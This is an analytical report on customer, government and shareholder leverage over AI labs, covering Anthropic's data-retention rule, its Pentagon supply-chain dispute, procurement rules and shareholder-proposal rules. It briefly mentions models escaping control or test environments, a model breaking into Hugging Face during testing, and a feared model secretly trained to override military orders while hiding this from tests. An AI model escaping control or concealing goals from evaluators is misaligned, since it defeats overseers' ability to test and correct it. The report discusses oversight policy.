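The clearest test of business customers' power began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic started keeping everything customers sent to and received from its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. It would delete the data after 30 days unless it was investigating misuse or was legally required to keep it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives "trust and safety" as the reason. A hacker can split an attack into many harmless-looking requests, and a lab that deletes each request immediately may never connect them.

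Some companies had negotiated contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, but Forrester found that the new rule overrode those agreements. A contract term may therefore do little to protect a customer who also wants the supplier's next model. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant says that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". They feared that their trade secrets would leak or help Anthropic build competing products, although Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train models on business customers' data.

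| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic's 30-day rule takes effect |
| July | The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warn companies against relying on frontier labs |
| August 19 | OpenAI previews a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data |
| About early September | Anthropic says it will drop the requirement |
| November 23 | Engadget reports that business customers can now keep the data on their own servers |

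OpenAI's offer made it easier for customers to threaten to leave. Its system would look for patterns of misuse across related requests and send the company only a narrow warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement under pressure from businesses less than three months after it began, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

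Customers almost certainly caused this concession. They had objected loudly to one rule, a rival had offered them what they wanted, and Anthropic then changed that rule. The warnings from Microsoft and Palantir are weaker evidence of what ordinary buyers thought, because both companies sell software that competes for the same budgets.

Anthropic's replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still checks automatically for misuse but lets customers store the records in cloud systems they control. Bonifacic (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that the option was available. If the automated checks work as well as the old system, customers gained privacy without making anyone else worse off. But the public has lost some protection if Anthropic's investigators sometimes need records that a customer won't hand over.

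Some buyers supported the original rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's announcement, includes supportive statements from security chiefs at Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, so they can't show how common that view was. But both companies must defend themselves against hackers, so they have a reason to want other customers monitored.

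### Did customers leave after the security incidents?

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, Axios reported. Some large customers, meanwhile, were becoming more cautious. Companies including Nvidia and Palantir restricted how their staff used advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Others demanded assurances about their data.

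These companies were mainly worried about their intellectual property. Forlini reports that the incidents added to that worry, because buyers thought an uncontrolled model might copy or publish their files. That fear is reasonable, but much narrower than the one that led Jacob Coxon to resign.

The labs' sales don't show customers leaving in large numbers. OpenAI's business revenue overtook its consumer revenue within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's total revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the data rule, several unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI among the reasons for the slowdown. Nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

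Buyers complained more openly about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and an executive who called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". In response, OpenAI cut prices across its range, and Anthropic estimated that its own cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

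### How easily can a business switch?

Investors disagree about how easily business customers can switch between AI labs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into the systems they use to test and release software that swapping models does not dislodge it. Sacra finds that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them whenever a new release changes which is better.

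Two surveys from 2025 suggest that few businesses change AI suppliers, though some use several models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed roughly 150 technical leaders and found that 11 percent had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37 percent used five or more models. Both samples were small, and both firms own stakes in AI companies.

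A company that already uses two labs can send its next project to the other one without rebuilding anything, so it can credibly threaten to move business even if it could never leave entirely. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, went further and moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. A serious safety concern could also make a company switch, but only if the company cared about it as much as it would about a threat to its business.

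Companies can also download an open model and run it on their own computers. They then control their data completely, but they need more expertise and may get weaker results. "You're trading control for responsibility," a security executive told Forlini. This choice also affects outsiders, because the developer of an open model can't see how people use it and can't cut off someone who uses it to plan an attack.

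### The risks that buyers won't pay to reduce

| Risk | Who bears most of the loss? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data leaks | The buyer | Limits on what the lab keeps |
| The model makes expensive mistakes | The buyer and its clients | Accuracy tests and compensation |
| The service goes down | The buyer | Refunds and a second supplier |
| An agent damages the buyer's systems | The buyer | Restricted access and activity logs |
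| A criminal uses the model against others | Strangers | Monitoring of customers |
| A model escapes control inside the lab | Potentially everyone | Outside evaluation and slower development |

Private companies have good reasons to demand protection from the first four risks. The last two are different. As an invented example, suppose a three-month delay to a new model would remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing the world $500 billion, making the delay worth $5 billion to society. If the delay also cost each of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers $100,000 in lost productivity, the total would be about $1.2 billion, so society should clearly want the delay.

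The customers might not benefit from the delay. If they would bear 5 percent of the damage from the disaster, the delay would be worth $250 million to them, or about $21,000 each, but it would cost each of them $100,000. Even if all 11,900 negotiated together, they would do better to oppose it. A customer acting alone has even less reason to ask for the delay, since its competitors would get the same protection for free.

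Some customers would prefer fewer safeguards. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Fully enforcing its rules would put that revenue, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at risk.

Buyers and the public share an interest in safer agents. A company that gives an agent access to its network wants strong evidence that the agent will stay within its instructions, and a lab that trains agents to do so for paying customers may make them safer for everyone else. However, most contracts cover only the product the customer buys. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a contract about the finished product would not have prevented it.

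Buyers could still ask for protections that help the public and cost them almost nothing. A contract could let a customer leave if the lab stopped giving independent evaluators access to its unreleased models, or blocked them from publishing what they found. Anthropic already gives METR that kind of access voluntarily, so it could accept the clause without changing its current practice. If it later withdrew the access, it would risk losing revenue, especially if any of its five largest customers had signed such a contract.

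## What happens when a government presses an AI company through its contracts?

A government can bargain over what it buys, as a bank or any other large customer can, but it can also shut a supplier out of public contracts and scare off the supplier's private customers. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried both on Anthropic to get it to remove limits on how the military could use Claude.

### The contract and its two limits

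US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave businesses. The military could use Claude to study foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

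In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts, making it harder to grant Anthropic an exception.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans much. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

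The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, said a company could criticize the government or decline its business, but could not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its two limits.

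### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military and keeping it out of military systems. Or he might treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

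Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. By September it was still the only American company to have received the label, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

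| Penalty | What it stopped | Status in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Blocked by a court in California |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Struck down by the same court |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Use of Claude in national security systems | Struck down by the same court |
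| Designation under a 2018 law | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld by an appeals court in Washington |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the penalties at issue in her case on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the 2010 law concerned sabotage by an "adversary" and did not let Hegseth stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

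The government's whole case for the 2010 designation was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military had installed it.

The government also raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to put its own moral judgments ahead of the military's orders. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a change. The concern was not absurd, because tests can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies to every AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining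 argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust largely to Anthropic's statements to the press.

The Washington court was more willing to accept the government's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of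 retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law with hostile states in mind, and that it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Because the cases involved different laws, both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Those contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

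On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still pending in October.

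### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Losing the Pentagon agreement itself cost Anthropic little revenue. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, or about 0.3 percent of the company's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about what might happen to them if they kept working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

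Anthropic prepared these figures itself for a lawsuit, and its accounts show no such collapse. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and Lin's order suspended the broadest penalties after only four weeks. The publicity also brought Claude new users. The public figures don't show whether Anthropic lost or gained money overall.

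Another company might not survive the same treatment. Anthropic earned nearly all its revenue elsewhere and could pay for lawsuits on both coasts. Trade associations told Lin that their members, many of whom depend on government work, feared similar penalties without warning or a hearing.

### The government still wanted Claude

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

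In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and offered it to selected partners for finding and fixing security flaws. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, and NASA had begun using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. By June many agencies wanted it, but the White House had not told them whether they could use it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

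Also in June, Trump barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves. The rule applies to every supplier and addresses much of the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth was supposed to consider less drastic measures like this one before designating Anthropic under the 2010 law, but Lin found no record that he had considered any.

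The Pentagon kept moving to other suppliers, and Constantin reports that by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. By late July, Congress was considering a defense bill for the next year that would ban labeling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026).

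### Buying power can remove limits too

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its last two limits. But Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of the others, and its rivals supplied the military on terms closer to what Hegseth wanted. Anthropic's limits now matter much less to the military than they did in 2025.

The same method could spread to civilian agencies. In March 2026, according to press reports, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract term that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful purpose. Under such a term, a developer would have to give up the government's business to forbid a lawful but dangerous use.

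People who want governments to demand safer AI should therefore consider that a law making it easier to exclude a supplier for poor safety testing could also make it easier to exclude one for being too cautious. Narrow grounds for exclusion, advance notice and a right to appeal would reduce that risk while still letting an agency reject a model that failed its tests.

The dispute also showed that the government depended on Anthropic. Officials gave themselves six months to stop using Claude, and agencies asked for Mythos within weeks of being told to drop the company. A buyer this dependent on a company can't easily threaten to stop using its products, whether it wants fewer safeguards or more.

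### What public buyers already require

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Does it affect training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on agencies' use of AI, April 2025 | Testing, impact assessments and human oversight for AI that affects people's rights or safety | The agency | No |
| US rules on buying AI, April 2025 | Protection of government data and the ability to change suppliers | The agency | Only by limiting the use of government data |
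| US rules on language models, December 2025 | Truthful and politically neutral answers | The agency, using documents from the supplier | Possibly |
| California's guidelines on generative AI, 2024 | Disclosure of AI in bids and a risk assessment | State officials | No |
| EU model contract clauses, 2025 | Risk management, good data, records and human oversight | The buyer, who can ask for an audit | Partly, for the system it buys |

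The White House's Office of Management and Budget wrote the three sets of federal rules. Of these, the April 2025 rules on use deal most with safety. If an agency uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit, for example, it must test the system first, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. These rules protect the people the agency makes decisions about, but they don't cover how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities or what happens inside its laboratory. Neither set of April rules covers national security systems.

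The federal rule most likely to change how a company trains its models is about political bias. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and free of ideological bias, and rules issued that December turned this into contract terms. A developer might meet these terms by changing the model's instructions, or it might have to retrain the model. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms, it can charge the supplier for removing the model. The government could enforce a safety requirement in the same way.

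California requires suppliers to disclose when a bid includes generative AI, and state officials assess the risks before buying it. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications, in which suppliers would explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. He also told the state to make its own assessment of any company that the federal government had labeled a supply chain risk, so California could keep buying from Anthropic regardless of what the Pentagon decided.

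The EU's clauses are voluntary. A city that buys software to screen welfare claims can add them to its contract, and the supplier must document the data it used to train the system and let the city audit it. The clauses work best for specialized products. A small city is unlikely to persuade a frontier lab to open its training records for a general chatbot. The clauses build on the EU's AI Act, which doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

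### Buying only from labs that accept outside testing

In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis proposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to include terms on safety and incident reporting in contracts. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it did not become law. It would have led agencies to examine the products they bought more closely, but would have done much less to increase scrutiny of models that companies had not yet released.

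A stronger condition would apply to the company as a whole. It might read:

> The agency will buy only from developers that let an independent evaluator test their most capable models, including unreleased ones, and publish the results. If a developer withdraws that access, the agency will place no new orders with that developer until it restores access.

This would cover models still in testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face. It would also give the six technology executives who promised Trump independent audits in the fall some reason to keep that promise, which they can now break without losing a sale.

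The evaluator could be either a private group, such as METR, or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A private group would be harder for the White House to control, but the government office could more easily see classified information about weapons. Either would need enough staff to test several labs' models at once.

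Even this condition would not limit training unless the contract specified what happens after a bad result. Otherwise, an evaluator could report that a model was escaping its test environment, and the lab could publish the report and keep training. The agency could refuse to buy from a lab that kept training past an agreed danger level, but that would be much harder to negotiate, and an administration worried about falling behind China might not want to enforce it.

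The amount a government spends with a lab also limits its leverage. Anthropic gave up $100 million a year from the Pentagon to keep two restrictions, so a lab might also give up government sales to avoid a costly delay. Accepting a testing requirement costs much less, especially for labs that already give evaluators access. If several governments adopted the same requirement, a lab that refused would lose more sales, and one that agreed would need to pass only one set of tests.

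### The limit on American states

States could try to fill the gap, but the Constitution limits how they can use their buying power. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law to punish companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. The state kept a list of these companies, which generally had to beat their competitors' bids by more than 10 percent to win a state contract. Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma three months later and let the president adjust them.

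The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) because the state's penalties interfered with the flexible approach that Congress had given the president, even though Massachusetts was acting through its own purchases. In 1986, the Court had similarly ruled against Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because it decided the state was trying to regulate those companies rather than choose the best supplier. But in 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency set labor terms for a construction project that the agency was paying for.

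These cases suggest that a state can lawfully test a chatbot before its own social workers use it. A law against buying from any company that supplies AI to the Pentagon would resemble the Burma law and would probably fail in court, because defense and foreign policy belong to the federal government. The proposal to require outside testing of all a company's most capable models is harder to judge. A state could argue that it needs to know whether a supplier can control its technology, but the company could reply that the state was using its contracts to regulate models it would never buy.

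In December 2025 Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI rules but leave states' power over their own purchases intact. If Congress followed that plan, procurement could become one of the few ways left for states to demand safer AI. But a state could not use its contracts to punish a developer for its opinions, because the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation by states as well as by the federal government.

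## What power do shareholders have over an AI company?

Shareholders can put requests to a vote, oppose directors, talk to managers, sue or sell their shares, but they can rarely order an AI company to do anything. Founders or a foundation control all of the main companies except Microsoft and Amazon. Shareholders could also lose their best-known tool, the shareholder proposal. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed to abolish the rule that lets them put proposals on the ballot.

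### How a shareholder proposal works

Most shareholders vote by proxy before the annual meeting instead of attending it. The company sends them a ballot, which authorizes someone at the meeting, usually an executive, to cast their votes. Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, requires listed companies to print qualifying shareholders' proposals on that ballot. Without the rule, an investor would usually have to pay to send every other shareholder a separate ballot.

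Fairly small investors can use the rule, and the minimum holding falls the longer they have owned their shares:

| Value of voting shares | Held for at least |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three years |
| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

Investors can't combine their holdings to reach a minimum for filing a shareholder proposal. Each can file one per meeting, of at most 500 words including the supporting argument. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026 can't file one before November 2027.

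A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of 13 grounds, for example if the proposal is misleading or the company has already done most of it. The ground that matters most to AI campaigners covers "ordinary business", such as which products a company sells. A proposal on such a subject can still qualify if it raises a significant policy question, but not if it would micromanage the company. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney use this ground to exclude proposals for reports on their use of AI. A proposal that Google stop training models above a certain size would be much easier to exclude, which helps explain why shareholders mostly ask AI companies for reports.

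A company can keep a proposal off the ballot for three years after shareholders last voted on much the same subject if support in that vote fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5 percent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 percent if they have voted twice, and 25 percent if they have voted three or more times.

Even a proposal that wins a majority is usually only advice. State law puts the board in charge of the business, so investors word most proposals as requests to keep the company from excluding them from the ballot. Shareholders can pass binding changes to a company's bylaws on matters such as how it elects directors, but they can't use a bylaw to delay a model's release. If a board ignores a majority vote, shareholders may vote against its members the following year, though this matters little to directors whose seats depend on a founder.

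### Directors, private talks, lawsuits and sales

A director who runs unopposed normally keeps the seat, although many companies require directors to offer their resignation if more votes are cast against them than for them. An investor can also nominate rival candidates, but campaigning for them at a large company can cost millions of dollars.

Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard do much of their persuading in private. Investors who file proposals also negotiate, and often withdraw a proposal in return for a promise from the company, so some concessions don't appear in the voting results. Fund managers have had to be more careful since February 2025, when SEC staff said that an investor with more than 5 percent of a company could face heavier disclosure duties if it made its support for directors depend on a particular change.

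Shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important to its value, such as a serious safety failure. They can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring grave risks, but they have to prove much more than poor judgment.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects as well as profit. Delaware law also lets holders of 2 percent of such a company sue to enforce that duty. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. At the $88.91 closing price Zinner gives for November 20, that is about 22,500 shares, which a small group of wealthy investors could easily buy. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but it isn't listed, and 2 percent of it would cost around $28 billion. A lawsuit against Anthropic would still be hard to win, because Delaware courts accept how directors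 balance profit against the other interests if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person would approve of the result.

When shareholders sell, their shares go to another investor and the company loses no money. The sellers also give up any vote they had. If the sales lower the share price, they can still hurt the company by making its employees' shares worth less and new shares harder to sell.

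### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff whether they agreed that it could. If they did, the staff sent a "no-action" letter, and the investor usually gave up. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering these requests for the coming annual-meeting season, except on whether state law allowed shareholders to vote on a proposal, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). On August 14, 2026, they stopped answering the state-law requests too, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC and the investor before excluding a proposal.

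Companies did not respond by excluding more proposals. By June 15, 2026, 66 percent of known proposals had reached a ballot, compared with 59 percent a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). Investors filed six federal lawsuits over exclusions. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the change "did not create the chaos that many feared" and concluded that companies and investors didn't need SEC staff between them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*).

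But companies may have excluded fewer proposals because they had no staff letter to protect them if an investor sued. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* also attributes the drop in exclusions to the staff's withdrawal. Investors could sue only because Rule 14a-8 still applied, so a calm season after the staff withdrew is poor evidence of what would happen if the rule were gone.

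On September 16, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents, as the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) sets out. Its legal reason is that Congress never gave it the authority to make such a rule. A fact sheet, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), adds several policy reasons:

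- The original arguments for the rule have not held up in practice or matter less today.
- Investors use it to influence companies in ways that don't fit its original purpose.
- The SEC has to make judgments about state law that others are better placed to make.
- States and companies have had little reason to develop rules of their own.

An investor can present a proposal at the meeting even if it isn't on the company's ballot. The SEC also wants to let executives more often vote the proxies they hold on such a proposal as they choose, except those of shareholders who have opted out. Most shareholders vote by proxy and many would probably not opt out, so executives could defeat a proposal with the votes of people who had never read it.

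Investors had objected before the SEC published its plan. ESG Dive reported that a coalition petitioned the agency to consider ending the no-action process while keeping the rule. The coalition argued that scattered shareholders have few other ways to hold managers to account. As You Sow (2026), a nonprofit that files many shareholder proposals, said that repealing the rule would end 83 years of federal enforcement of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk.

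Repeal would move disputes to the states where companies are incorporated, according to Ballotpedia, and the rules there could be much less generous to investors. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies accept proposals only from investors who hold at least $1 million worth of the voting shares, or 3 percent of them. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game* notes that it is also unclear how state law treats proposals that don't bind the board. If a state gave shareholders no right to vote on such proposals, a company incorporated there could refuse nearly every proposal about AI.

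The SEC allowed 60 days for public comment after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The commissioners must vote again before the repeal takes effect, and opponents could then challenge it in court.

### Founders who can't be outvoted

Alphabet has three kinds of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which don't trade on the stock market. Together they have 52.9 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta through a similar arrangement.

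Control also makes it harder to bring a proposal back. After three votes, a proposal needs 25 percent support overall to be refiled. The last column below shows how much support from other shareholders it would take to reach that level if every share is voted and the controlling owners vote no.

| Company | Controlling owners' votes | Most a proposal can win without them | Support needed from everyone else to reach 25% |
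|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Amazon | None | 100% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Alphabet | 52.9% | 47.1% | 53% |
| Meta | 60.8% | 39.2% | 64% |
| SpaceX | 85.1% before its listing | 14.9% | Impossible |

If Elon Musk had kept 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes after the listing, a proposal that every other shareholder supported would get only 14.9 percent, less than the 15 percent needed after a second vote.

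Big investors have opposed dual-class share structures for years but still buy the shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have slightly trailed theirs. Investors therefore have little financial reason to avoid dual-class companies.

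Founder control can help or harm safety, because a controlling founder can delay or release a profitable model even if most other shareholders object.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic splits control among several groups. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of shares:

| Who holds the shares | Class | What they can vote on |
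|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | The election and removal of most directors, four of the seven |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | F (one share) | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters |
| The public, and others with ordinary shares | A | The same matters as the founders, with 49.9% of the vote |
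| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Suppose the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous. The trustees couldn't forbid it, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But they could replace their four directors with people who opposed the release. Those four would be a majority of the board, and a board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The founders couldn't use their 50.1 percent to block the replacements, because it doesn't count in the election of those four directors.

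The founders would then need their employees' support. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would also have a formal vote on some questions. They could use it to protect the trust, or to help the founders overrule it if they thought the trustees were endangering the company and the value of their shares.

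Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share disappears once their jointly owned company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters, while the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety. The trust's four trustees in October were a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank.

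Trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders can't replace them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) could not find this power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which isn't public. Outsiders therefore couldn't check exactly how secure the trust was.

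Public shareholders may decide a vote if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A shares. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they otherwise generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Zinner points out that suppliers that own shares without a general vote also have contractual rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw on their financing, but these contracts don't show that any supplier has used those rights to press the company.

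### OpenAI before its listing

OpenAI's investors can't use Rule 14a-8 until the company goes public, which it now expects to do in 2027. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. Normally, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

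The committee is formally a stronger check than anything outside shareholders have at Alphabet or Meta. Its weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by having the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

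A stock market listing could lead to changes in this arrangement. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a reasonable price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Until then, campaigners who want OpenAI held to its promises may have more success with the attorney general's office than with the company's investors.

### How did everyone else vote?

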